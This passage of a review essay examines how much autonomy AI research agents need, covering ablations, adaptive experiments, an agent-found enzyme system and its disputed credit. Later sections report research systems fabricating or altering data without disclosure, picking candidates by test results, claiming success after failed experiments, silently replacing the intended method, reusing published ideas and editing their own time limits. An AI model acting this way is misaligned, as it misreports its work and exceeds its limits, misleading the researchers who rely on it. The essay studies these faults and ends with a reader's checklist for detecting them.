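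Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers count the budget. A step in a search usually uses more tokens than an independent attempt, because the prompt includes earlier programs. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) therefore repeated the comparison with the same number of tokens for each method. Its audit of the winning programs also eliminated the headline fivefold improvement on one task. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) tested three search strategies on five tasks and found that the ranking changed with the budget. On one task, the strategy that looked worst with one starting point was the best with forty. Most papers report a comparison at a single budget, and such a comparison can therefore favour almost any method.

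#### One agent or several

Co-Scientist's developers attribute part of its performance to its team of specialised agents. Other researchers have tested whether several agents do better than one with the same computing, and the results mostly favour the single agent. *PACE* (2026) pooled 474 comparisons from eight studies, each between a multi-agent system and either repeated sampling or a method with a matched budget. The multi-agent system was no more accurate in 352 of them (74%), and was about 4 percentage points less accurate on average. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave both kinds of system the same number of thinking tokens, and single agents did as well or better on questions that require combining several facts.

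The effect of using multiple agents depends heavily on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) tested 260 configurations with matched computing. Agents working in parallel without a central coordinator improved performance by 9.2% in web navigation, which has many paths to explore. In planning tasks, where each step limits the next, every multi-agent arrangement reduced performance, by 39% to 70%. The proposed explanation is that the agents have to divide a fixed budget and spend part of it on coordination.

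Two papers report contrary results. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) found that on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, debates between agents were more accurate than a majority vote over one model's answers that used the same amount of computing. A single model that repeatedly revised its own answer did worse than one that answered once. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) reports that agents make better use of extra computing in small teams with a shared forum than on their own. Both results fit the idea that exchanging information helps when agents would otherwise repeat the same work or mistakes.

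### Tools and criticism

Gottweis and colleagues also tested Co-Scientist's parts separately. Literature search had the largest effect. They gave the Reflection agent, which reviews hypotheses, ideas that had already been published and so should have scored low for novelty. The agent gave them an average score of 6.14 out of 10 without search and 2.38 with it.

The other parts had smaller effects:

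| Change | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature search for reviews | Correctness score for published ideas, out of 10 | 7.4 | 8.46 |
| Literature search for reviews | AUC on GPQA | 0.643 | 0.651 |
| Evolution agent | Precision on GPQA | 70.9% | 75.4% |
| Evolution agent | Quality score from an automated judge | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Meta-review agent | AUC on the team's own questions | 0.521 | 0.597 |
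| Meta-review agent | AUC on GPQA | 0.629 | 0.634 |

GPQA is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. AUC is the probability that a review scores a correct solution higher than an incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Even with the Meta-review agent, the reviews' AUC was only somewhat above 0.5. The Ranking agent also judged good hypotheses more accurately when prompted for a scientific debate than for a simple comparison, and the order of the hypotheses influenced the result less.

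Literature search is therefore the best-supported part of the system, at least for recognising old ideas. But a search tool doesn't require much autonomy. A fixed program could run a search for each hypothesis and add the results to the prompt, and LawZero's Predictor could use the same tool to answer queries more accurately.

The Evolution agent's gain of 4.5 percentage points is harder to interpret because the agent makes additional calls to the model. The gain may come from this extra computing rather than from how the agent revises hypotheses. GPQA questions also have known answers, unlike research hypotheses. The most relevant ablation for autonomy would replace the Supervisor, which decides what each agent does next, with a fixed schedule. The paper describes no such test, and AlphaEvolve's ablations had the same gap.

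### Freedom to write code and keep a memory

ARIA came closer to testing freedom itself. In a second simulated task, Albert had to combine 40 base compounds into the best possible material. The compounds interacted in unexpected ways, and each experiment reduced the score, as it would use up money in a real laboratory. ARIA compared four configurations:

- Fixed: the model could only use the instruments.
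- Code: it could also write and run its own programs, such as an optimiser.
- Memory: it could use the instruments and record general advice on strategy for later runs, but no specific answers.
- Memory and code: it could do both.

Two OpenAI models and two Gemini models each made 50 attempts in each configuration. ARIA found "surprisingly little automatic benefit" from the added mechanisms. Writing code also made the running time less predictable. Some programs were useful, but others led to long sessions of debugging or optimisation. The test conditions favoured writing code, because writing and running a program counted as no more than a single experiment.

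With 50 attempts per configuration, a comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.56 standard deviations. ARIA could therefore have missed a modest benefit, but probably not a large one. The result also applies to only one simulated problem, and code might matter more in a task such as Kosmos's, where the system has to analyse a large dataset.

Even the Fixed configuration was an agent, because the Director chose each experiment after seeing earlier results. The study therefore shows that extra freedom added little to an existing agent, but not what would happen without one. ARIA did include an optimiser that its staff had built with a coding tool after studying the problem. This is a useful benchmark for what a good fixed program can achieve, but the staff had far more knowledge of the task than was available to Albert.

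Memory seems to matter more when it contains results. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes teams of agents that share their best program, a log of results and a list of dead ends. When each agent worked alone without this information, the score on a task about communication between cells fell from 0.924 to 0.435. ARIA's memory carried only general advice from one run to the next, which may be why it helped so little.

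There is also evidence that choosing experiments in response to earlier results can help a great deal. The system in *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) compares several possible mechanisms to decide which data to collect next, within a limited number of experiments. Removing this step substantially lowered performance on all three benchmarks, which supports one of the main arguments for a closed research loop. But the LawZero design would also use earlier results to choose experiments, through a formula for information gain, while people decided whether to run each one. The benefit of adapting to results therefore doesn't necessarily depend on autonomy.

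An agent loop can even reduce performance on purely intellectual tasks. *AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025) tested how well language models plan ablation experiments for machine-learning papers. A single model told to reason step by step did better than an agent. The best system found only 45% of the ablations in the original papers.

These results agree with the experience of Robin's and ERA's developers, who both settled on a fixed procedure.

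### Human selection

In most of the laboratory studies, experts chose a few hypotheses to test from a list. Much of a system's success may be due to their choices if they can recognise good ideas. If they can't, their approval of an untested idea is weak evidence that the idea is good.

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested how well such judgments hold up. In the blind study mentioned earlier, the same group had collected research ideas about language models from human experts and from an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and reviewers rated the AI's ideas as more novel. According to the summary in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the system searched the literature, generated 4,000 ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament.

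For the follow-up, the team recruited 43 researchers and randomly gave each one an idea on a topic that researcher had chosen. Of the 43 ideas, 19 came from people and 24 from the AI. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out their idea and wrote a short paper about it. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives the average scores out of 10.

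| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. Afterwards the AI's ideas scored lower on all four, but these final differences were not statistically significant when each idea was counted once. The study therefore shows that the AI's initial lead disappeared, but not that its ideas were worse.

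The people who carried out the AI's ideas were slightly more familiar with their topics than the other group, but spent 19 fewer hours on average. Reviewers rated the two groups almost equally on faithfulness to the original idea and on code quality, so poor execution probably doesn't explain the drop.

Part of the fall in ratings may come from how the AI's ideas were chosen, because a tournament that picks a few ideas from thousands tends to pick ones that look better than they are. Co-Scientist also ranks its hypotheses in a tournament, so experts' ratings of their novelty and impact could fall after laboratory tests too.

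The human reviewers were not much better at predicting which ideas would succeed. Si and colleagues found that scores given before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases. For the AI's ideas, the correlation between excitement scores was moderately negative. This makes it less likely that experts add most of the value when they choose from a list of untested proposals, at least in this field. An oncologist choosing among known drugs has more evidence to use, such as clinical trials and side effects.

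When Sakana's team chose which manuscripts to submit, the experiments were already done, so the team could check whether the code ran and matched the idea. This is much easier than predicting whether an idea will work, and selecting this way could greatly raise the apparent quality of a system's output.

Neither the Co-Scientist team nor the Robin team reported testing the experts' choices alongside a random draw from the same list, a comparison that would show how much the experts added.

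### How many candidates a fair comparison needs

The laboratory tests were also far too small to separate these explanations. The following calculation does not come from any of the studies above. Suppose 30% of the drugs that an agentic system proposes are active in a dish, compared with 20% of those from a single call to the same model. The standard formula for the number of drugs to test from each source is

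n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With p₁ = 0.3, p₂ = 0.2 and p̄ = 0.25, the formula gives about 293 drugs from each source, or 586 in total.

Larger differences are much easier to detect:

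| Success rates | Candidates needed from each source |
|---|---|
| 30% and 20% | about 293 |
| 40% and 20% | about 81 |
| 60% and 20% | about 22 |

Each round of single-drug tests for Co-Scientist and Robin covered only three to ten drugs, so adding a comparison group of the same size would not have helped much. If four of five drugs chosen by an agent worked and only one of five from a single model call did, Fisher's exact test would give p = 0.21, well above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

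Several hundred tests would be expensive in animals or organoids, but some other experiments cost less. OpenAI's partner tested 322 of GPT-6.2's protein designs in one study. If half of that many designs came from an agent and half from the same model without a loop, the comparison would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 20% and 34%.

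## Which research tasks need a system that chooses its own next step

The existing ablations are too few and too small to settle how much autonomy adds, but there is also a theoretical argument that it must add something. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argues that "agent AIs", which act and learn from the results, will beat "tool AIs", which only answer questions, both commercially and intellectually. LawZero's Scientist AI would be a tool in this sense.

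The commercial argument for removing the person from a process rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that limits how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. If waiting for a person takes up half the time, speeding up everything else can at most double the overall speed. The benefit of removing the person therefore grows as the AI improves.

The intellectual argument is more relevant to science. A system that is good at choosing actions can also choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and which experiments to run. Most data teach a system very little, because it can already predict them. A program that has seen 99 photos of dogs and one of a cat needs more cat photos, which an agent could collect. Gwern also points out that some successes require a long chain of correct actions. A robot arm moving at random would almost never grip an object, so a system that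 only studied records of random movements would have almost no successes to learn from. An agent can repeat its best attempt and improve on it.

Gwern adds a short proof that the best possible agent can't be worse than the best tool, since an agent can always choose to do nothing but answer questions, which makes it a tool. Real agents can fall short for any of three reasons Gwern acknowledges: they need enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, they are harder to build, and they can take far more computing to train.

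Many of Gwern's examples also involve only very mild agency. A network that concentrates on one part of an image is choosing an action, but only inside its own computation. LawZero could use such a network without giving it a goal in the outside world. The serious disagreement is about experiments, where each result can change what is worth doing next.

### Sixteen doses

Suppose the biologists with the wheat fungus want to find the lowest dose, out of 16, that stops it growing. They know that the highest dose works, and that if a dose works, every higher dose does too.

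If they fix all their tests in advance, they need 15 dishes, one for each dose except the highest. If they left out dose 7, for example, they might not be able to tell whether the answer is 7 or 8. If they can choose each test after seeing the last result, they need only four. They start with dose 8. If the fungus stops growing, the answer is between 1 and 8, and otherwise it is between 9 and 16. Either way eight doses remain, and three more tests cut these to four, then two, then one.

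The advantage grows quickly with the number of doses. With 1,024 doses, the biologists would need 10 tests instead of 1,023. Gwern cites a similar result for machine learning. In a simple problem, a program that chooses its own examples can reach an error rate of ε with a number of examples proportional to log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε.

Adapting to results can therefore help a lot, but it doesn't require an agent. A technician or a program a few lines long could test the middle of the remaining range each time. The information-gain formula that LawZero would use gives the same answer, since the first test is expected to give 1 bit of information at dose 8 but only 0.34 bits at dose 1, where the result is easy to guess.

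Adapting also takes time. If each dish needs a week, the biologists have these options:

| Plan | Dishes | Weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Test 15 doses at once | 15 | 1 |
| Test doses 4, 8 and 12, then three doses in the range that remains | 6 | 2 |
| Test one dose at a time | 4 | 4 |

Dishes are cheap, so most biologists would probably choose one of the first two plans. The third would make more sense if each test used up a rare sample.

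Real tests are also sometimes wrong, and one wrong result at dose 8 would send the search into the wrong half. If each dish gives the wrong result 10% of the time, a test provides at most 0.53 bits of information. Picking one dose out of 16 takes 4 bits, so a nearly certain answer would take at least 7.5 tests on average. A fixed rule can handle these errors too, by keeping a probability for each dose and always running the test expected to be most informative.

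### Where a fixed rule is not enough

The dose problem is unusually simple because the biologists can list every possible test and every possible answer. If they wanted to know how the compound works, they could vary the strain, the temperature, the nutrients and many other conditions. Ten conditions with five settings each give 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, experiments, and that list would still omit any condition nobody had thought to vary. A formula can score only the experiments on the list, so a person or a system has to propose any others.

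Language models are fairly good at proposing experiments because they can draw on ideas from the whole literature. But a system can do this without choosing its own next step. Biologists could ask it for ten proposals and pick one.

LawZero's formula also accounts for only the next experiment. Replacing the worn seals on a furnace reveals nothing about any theory of crystal growth, so it would score close to zero. Yet when Google's team replaced them, the team's later experiments became far more informative. A system that scored such preparations highly would have to plan several steps ahead towards a goal, which is roughly what agency means.

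The practical case for agents is stronger when the task is a long chain of code. Suppose an analysis has 200 steps, and each has a 1% chance of failing unexpectedly, for example because a column of data is in the wrong units. A script written in advance would finish only 13% of the time. A person could monitor the script and repair each failure, but if each step takes a minute to run and ten minutes for the person to approve, the analysis takes 37 hours instead of a little over three.

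An ordinary loop can handle some failures. When a program crashes, ERA gives it a low score and moves on. But ERA can't deal with a failure that the score doesn't reflect, such as an error in the scoring code. An agent could in principle notice that something is wrong and investigate, although Ríos-García and colleagues found that their agents often ignored the evidence they had gathered.

### How long does each test take?

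The need for autonomy therefore depends heavily on how fast the results come back. Suppose a person takes an hour to choose each next step. The times per test in this table are only illustrative:

| Test | Time per test | Effect of waiting an hour for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a step in a proof | 10 seconds | 361 times as long |
| Running a data analysis | 10 minutes | 7 times as long |
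| Growing a fungus in a dish | 1 week | 0.6% longer |

Requiring a person to approve every step nearly halts work on proofs and programs, but the delay hardly matters in a laboratory. Although good choices are more valuable there because each test costs more, a person has plenty of time to make them. A system that chose better experiments than a biologist would be very valuable, but it could just as well recommend them to the biologist.

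### Proofs and programs

Mathematical results are among the easiest in science to check. A computer can verify every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean, so it will reject a model's mistakes even if the model makes thousands of them on the way to a proof.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results on open problems, all from an unreleased model. One is a proof of Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, finding even a slightly better approximation than a standard method provides is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem whose answers a computer can check quickly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) notes in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof has a Lean certificate. The day after the release, he also wrote that people had understood almost none of the new proofs. The complexity theorist Dana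 Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, told him that the Unique Games proof read like the work of someone on psychedelics.

The model seems to have largely directed itself. OpenAI said a single agent produced almost all of the results from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. While working, the model had to choose an approach, decide which intermediate results to prove, and give up on ideas that weren't working.

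However, people had already supplied the questions. Most famous open problems come with a precise statement and a community that agrees they matter. OpenAI also uses such problems to test its models. During an evaluation in May 2026, one of its models disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026).

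Proofs might need more self-direction than AlphaEvolve's problems because a half-finished proof has no score, whereas AlphaEvolve can rank any two programs by their scores and so use a fixed rule to decide which to improve. Lean can confirm that an intermediate result is true, but not that it will help prove the theorem, so the model has to judge that. However, the model may have needed only to think for a long time, without any of the tools or planning loops of a typical agentic system. Using the same three hours of computing for many short, independent attempts would show how much the long chain of choices mattered.

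Automated checking also has limits. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, repeats OpenAI's warning that not all the results have Lean versions and that some of those without them "could have issues". Mathematicians have to check those results themselves, which is slower.

Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem was a different kind of task. Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s, but a full proof in Lean must include every detail that mathematicians normally skip. Dozens of Anthropic's agents completed the first full Lean proof in September 2026. A team of 1,000 agents then reproduced it with general tools and a shared database, as Martin (2026) describes in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*.

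People already knew the theorem and how to prove it, so this project took less originality than the Unique Games proof, but it took a huge amount of labour. It suits a large team because agents can work on different parts at the same time and Lean can check each part separately. A fixed program could have handed out the parts only if someone had first written a complete list of them, and working out that list is a large share of the job.

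### Slow and costly tests

Generating many candidates and checking them all works well when checking is nearly free. Suppose one candidate in a thousand is right and each costs $5 to generate. A success then costs $5,000 on average if checking is free, but about $2 million if each check is a $2,000 laboratory experiment.

Zitnik and colleagues argue that to close the loop between hypothesis and experiment in biomedicine, an AI system would have to reason over days to months and learn from feedback that is sparse, delayed and noisy. Robin's team, for example, tested only 15 drugs in two rounds, while a program search may get more results than that in its first few minutes. If noise distorted two of those 15 results, a system could easily draw the wrong lesson.

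In the proposed solution, the AI would keep reviewing its hypotheses as results came in, and keep a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it. This record would be useful because an experiment often takes so long that other results have changed what is known by the time it ends. Scientists would choose which experiments to pursue, so the solution does not rely on full autonomy.

This is close to the research cycle Bengio and colleagues proposed, even though Zitnik and colleagues write mainly about agents. The main difference is that an agent might spend days searching papers and running analyses before it recommends an experiment. Nobody has compared the two approaches on the same laboratory problem.

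### A search through 1.9 billion protein clusters

Looking at an entry in a large database takes little effort, but it may be impossible to specify in advance what would be interesting. Freedom to follow up something odd should help most in this kind of search.

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its agents had found a previously unknown enzyme system while searching for new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes the search. Anthropic's team gave the agents one brief and a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. The agents ran on Claude Mythos 5 and then worked for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 sessions. One agent planned and carried out each task, a second reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks. They found about 200,000 clusters of reverse transcriptases,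 scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and sent 19 reports to people.

One report described array-associated reverse transcriptases (ART) in the DNA of phages. Each system has the enzyme, a partner gene and an array of 3 to 21 copies of a repeated DNA sequence. The layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic's scientists found in the laboratory that the array produces distinct short RNAs. They have not shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on these RNAs, so the discovery is a new family whose function is unknown.

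*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* argues that a conventional pipeline would have missed the discovery. Such pipelines sort genes by features that people chose in advance, so they overlook anything unusual outside those features. The transcripts show that an agent picked out the repeats "by eye" while reading raw DNA next to an odd enzyme. It then counted them, compared them with known systems and searched the literature, following a side path that nobody had planned.

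ART is the best example so far of a discovery that depended on a system choosing its next step, but a less autonomous program might have found it too. The program could have shown the model 10,000 letters of DNA for each of the 3,564 families and asked whether anything looked strange. The model would have read about 36 million letters, while the agents used 215.6 million tokens. It would still have needed to recognise the repeats, but not to decide where to look. Running this program on the same database would show how much the agents' autonomy contributed.

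#### Who found it, and who guided the search?

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says that the agents had "only high-level direction from our scientists". Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude, according to Hunt's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). He didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested.

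Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). If so, the agents reached the Copenhagen result independently. The search would then be a useful test of their ability, much like Co-Scientist's test with the phage tails, but the Copenhagen team would still have found the system first.

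It is harder to tell how much people guided the agents. The transcripts record what the agents did during the 21.5 hours, but not why people chose reverse transcriptases, what the team already suspected, or whether it discarded earlier runs. Choosing one enzyme family out of thousands narrows the search a great deal. Yoon and colleagues say they picked it as a test case, partly because these enzymes often work with a partner protein and RNAs encoded nearby. ART fits that pattern, so people gave the agents a promising place to search even if nobody helped them after that.

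### Choosing the question

Very few projects have let a system choose what to work on. The physicist Matthew Schwartz came close when he stopped giving Claude his own problems and let it look for ones that suited it. *Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz, 2026) describes how this led him to build BootLoops, a toolkit for exact calculations. Claude found uses for the same calculations in ecology, population genetics and about a dozen other fields. The connections were often correct but didn't much interest scientists in those fields, so Schwartz brought in experts to steer the work towards questions they cared about.

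This is only one project, but the difficulty is easy to understand. A checker can confirm that a calculation is right and a literature search can suggest that it is new, but neither can show whether ecologists have any use for it.

Most scientists don't seem to hand over this decision. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists. The scientists often asked for directions to explore, but when they developed a specific research question, they usually supplied their own question or idea and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it. They also asked for clarification, checks or changes after about a third of their requests. They were using a chatbot, so the figures may not apply to scientists who run long agentic projects.

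### The queue for the laboratory

Generating hypotheses faster is of limited use if nobody has time to test them. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They spent most of that time on more research. But about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Respondents also reported a shift towards safer questions and substantial time spent checking AI output.

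These are the scientists' own estimates, and most of the authors work at Google or Google DeepMind. A longer backlog isn't always bad, since it could mean that a laboratory has better ideas to choose from. Still, the result fits the rest of the evidence. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that AI helps less with lab experiments than with desk work. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, says the biggest question for science funders is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas.

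Suppose a laboratory can test five hypotheses a month and 10% of its hypotheses are right. It makes one discovery every two months. If an AI system increases the number of new hypotheses from five a month to fifty without making them better, the backlog grows by 45 a month and the rate of discovery stays the same. If the system instead helps the laboratory pick hypotheses that are right 20% of the time, the rate of discovery doubles.

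LawZero's Predictor and Co-Scientist's tournament are both meant to improve the choice of which hypotheses to test, but neither has yet been shown to raise a real laboratory's success rate. Doubling the number of experiments a laboratory can run would also double its discoveries, whichever kind of system wrote the hypotheses.

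## How autonomous research systems go wrong, and the cost of checking them

An autonomous research system saves time only if getting a sound study from it takes less time than doing the study without it. Suppose a study would take a researcher w hours without the system, a share s of the system's studies are sound, and checking each one takes c hours. The researcher then spends an average of c/s hours checking for each sound study, so c must be less than s × w. In the follow-up study by Si and colleagues, carrying out one research idea took 103 hours on average. At that figure, each check would have to take less than about 26 hours if a quarter of the system's studies were sound, or about 10 hours if a tenth were. Even these limits assume that checking catches every fault, and many faults leave no trace in the finished paper.

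### Faults that the paper doesn't show

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested the second version of Sakana's AI Scientist and Agent Laboratory, another open-source system that takes a machine-learning project from plan to paper. They invented a task that no model could have seen in training. Each example is a row of coloured shapes, and a program has to learn the hidden rule that determines whether the row is accepted or rejected. The rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place.

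The systems first had to choose four of 20 datasets, each listed with the best score so far. Agent Laboratory chose the first four on the list in 82% of the runs in which it chose any datasets, although the order was random. Sakana's system made 47% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels. When the researchers hid the earlier scores, which had revealed the difficulty, that share fell to 18%.

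The researchers next tested for data leakage, in which test answers end up in the training data. They gave 20% or 30% of the test examples the wrong label, so a program that had learned the rule perfectly should score only about 80% or 70%. They found no sign of leakage in either system. But Sakana's system reported scores of 100% in three of its 20 runs and 97% in another, after making up data or using only part of the real data. Agent Laboratory changed the data in two of its 20 runs and did not report the change in either paper.

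The systems also received two equally valid measures of accuracy. Luo and colleagues found no evidence that either system deliberately picked the more flattering one, but the choices were erratic. In all 20 runs where one particular measure was listed first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure. When the order was reversed, it usually reported both. Sakana's system reported neither measure in 16 of 40 runs and used its own instead.

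The most serious fault was choosing candidates by their test results. A researcher should choose between methods using separate validation data and look at the test results only at the end. Luo and colleagues gave each system five candidate experiments and swapped the test results so that the candidate with the best validation score had the worst test score. After the swap, Sakana's system picked the candidate with the best validation score 32% of the time, down from 82%, and the one with the worst validation score 49% of the time, up from 0%.

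Picking the best of many test scores can show an improvement where there is none. If a system tries 20 methods that all have a true accuracy of 70%, each on its own random test set of 1,000 examples, luck alone would raise the best score to about 73%.

Not all of these faults come from autonomy. Both systems select on test results because their programmers gave the scoring step access to those results, and a fixed search program built the same way would have the same bias. Hiding the test results until the end would largely fix it. The undisclosed changes to the data are more closely tied to autonomy, because they depend on the freedom to rewrite an inconvenient experiment. Human researchers do all these things too, but Luo and colleagues didn't give them the task, so they can't say whether the systems do these things more often.

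### What an auditor can catch

Luo and colleagues then tested whether another language model could detect the faults. This auditor received either the paper alone or the paper with the code and full logs. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in the published version of the study, report that it was right 53.7% of the time from the paper alone and 81.5% of the time with everything. Half of the cases contained a fault, so guessing would score 50%. The 2025 version used a somewhat less accurate auditor but gives more detail:

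| Fault | Caught from the paper alone | Caught with logs and code | False alarms with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of benchmark | 67% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 83% | 22% |
| Misuse of measures | 42% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection on test results | 32% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 47% | 78% | 30% |

When it saw only the paper, the auditor also raised false alarms on about 44% of the sound cases, so its warnings were almost uninformative. Full logs help a lot, but people are still needed. If 20 out of 100 papers had a fault, the auditor with full logs would flag about 16 of them, along with 24 sound papers. Someone would have to examine all 40 to find the 16, and the other four faulty papers would go undetected.

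The auditor had also received rules for spotting each fault, and the researchers had planted some of the faults themselves. It might do worse on kinds of fault nobody had anticipated. The study doesn't measure what human reviewers would catch, although the two published reviews of Sakana's workshop paper both missed the overlap between its training and test data.

### Claims of success after failed experiments

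Autonomous research systems sometimes report success despite clear evidence of failure. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to get from an idea to a machine-learning paper with very little scaffolding. Agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro handled the ideas, plans and evaluation, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote the programs and the text.

Three of the four attempts failed. The fourth produced a paper on the weaknesses of one method for detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors, accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions, including this paper. One success in four attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 1% to 81%.

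One of the failed projects was supposed to train a model of a simple game world together with a planner that searches ahead in it. Training completed less than 1% of the required steps in an hour, so Claude Code replaced the planner with a simpler standard method. Trehan and Chopra call this implementation drift, and it happened in all three failed attempts. In this case, the evaluation agent flagged the change. It also flagged that the test was too easy, because the new method and the baseline (the existing method used for comparison) both scored almost perfectly.

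In another case, the agents went ahead with a comparison even though the baseline was performing 95% below its established level, which made the comparison meaningless. Drafts claimed to be the first work of their kind regardless of the results. Trehan and Chopra trace part of the problem to the evaluation agent, which relied on the coding agent's summaries instead of the raw logs. They suspect that training models to please people also contributes, but they didn't test this.

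They list four other failure modes:

- The agents went back to outdated software that was common in their training data, even when the instructions ruled it out.
- They lost track of earlier decisions and settings in long projects.
- They lacked the unwritten know-how of a field, such as which baseline suits which task.
- They designed weak experiments, for example with only one random starting point.

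The successful project also needed human help. A person spotted faulty output that the agents had missed, and people worked with Claude Code on two rounds of editing, the second to tone down the paper's claims. The team still rated both the execution and the writing as at least 95% AI on the conference's checklist.

### Old ideas in new words

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to presume that the ideas in 50 AI-written research documents had been copied and to look for the sources. The experts judged that 18 documents (36%) either copied a method or borrowed much of it without credit, and the source papers' authors confirmed 12 (24% of the 50). The confirmed cases include three of ten showcase papers from the first version of Sakana's AI Scientist.

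Another confirmed case came from the system whose ideas reviewers had rated as more novel than human ones in Si and colleagues' blind study. The proposal matched a published method step by step, but renamed the method's "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph". Reviewers who only ask whether an idea seems new can easily miss this kind of overlap.

Gupta and Pruthi didn't have experts search human proposals in the same way, so the 24% can't be compared with a human rate. Telling the experts to presume copying may also have made them too suspicious. In four cases, the source papers' authors lowered the similarity score by at least two points out of five, though the confirmed figure accounts for this.

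Software did much worse than the experts. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o each recognised about 89% of the copies when they could see the source. When they had to find it through a literature search, the rates fell to 51% and 69%. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, caught none of the 36 copies the team gave it. The main difficulty is therefore finding the source paper, and a research system faces it too when checking whether its own ideas are new.

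### Changing the limits

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that Sakana's first version also edited the code to allow more time after an experiment ran over its limit, instead of making the experiment faster. The incident was small, and such changes are easy to prevent if the scaffold enforces the limit from outside the code that the system can edit. But an unnoticed change would make comparisons with other systems unfair, because Sakana's would have used more computing.

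### Do newer models still do this?

Most of this evidence comes from models released in 2024 and 2025. The published version of Luo and colleagues' study came out in October 2026 but covers the same two systems. Sakana's system wrote its code with o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025. Trehan and Chopra blame some of the failures on the length of the projects. Newer models can complete much longer tasks, so they may lose track of earlier decisions less often.

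Better models haven't removed the problem entirely. Even with its safeguards, Google's August 2026 system sometimes wrote papers that described a different method from the one in the code or reported only the favourable results. Luo's and Trehan's teams found these faults, among others, in older systems.

### Checks for a reader

| Possible fault | What to ask for | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Easy or arbitrary benchmarks | The list of datasets considered | Is there a reason for the choice besides a good score? |
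| Changed data | The code that loads the data | Do the source and the number of examples match the paper? |
| Switched measures | The plan from before the experiment | Does the paper report the measure in the plan? |
| Selective reporting | Logs of every run, including abandoned ones | How many runs were there, and who or what saw the test results? |
| False success | Raw results | Does the baseline reach its published score? |
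| A different method | The code | Does the code contain the method in the title? |
| Reused ideas | A specialist in the topic | What is the closest earlier paper? |
| Changed limits | Usage records from outside the system | Did the system stay within its budget? |

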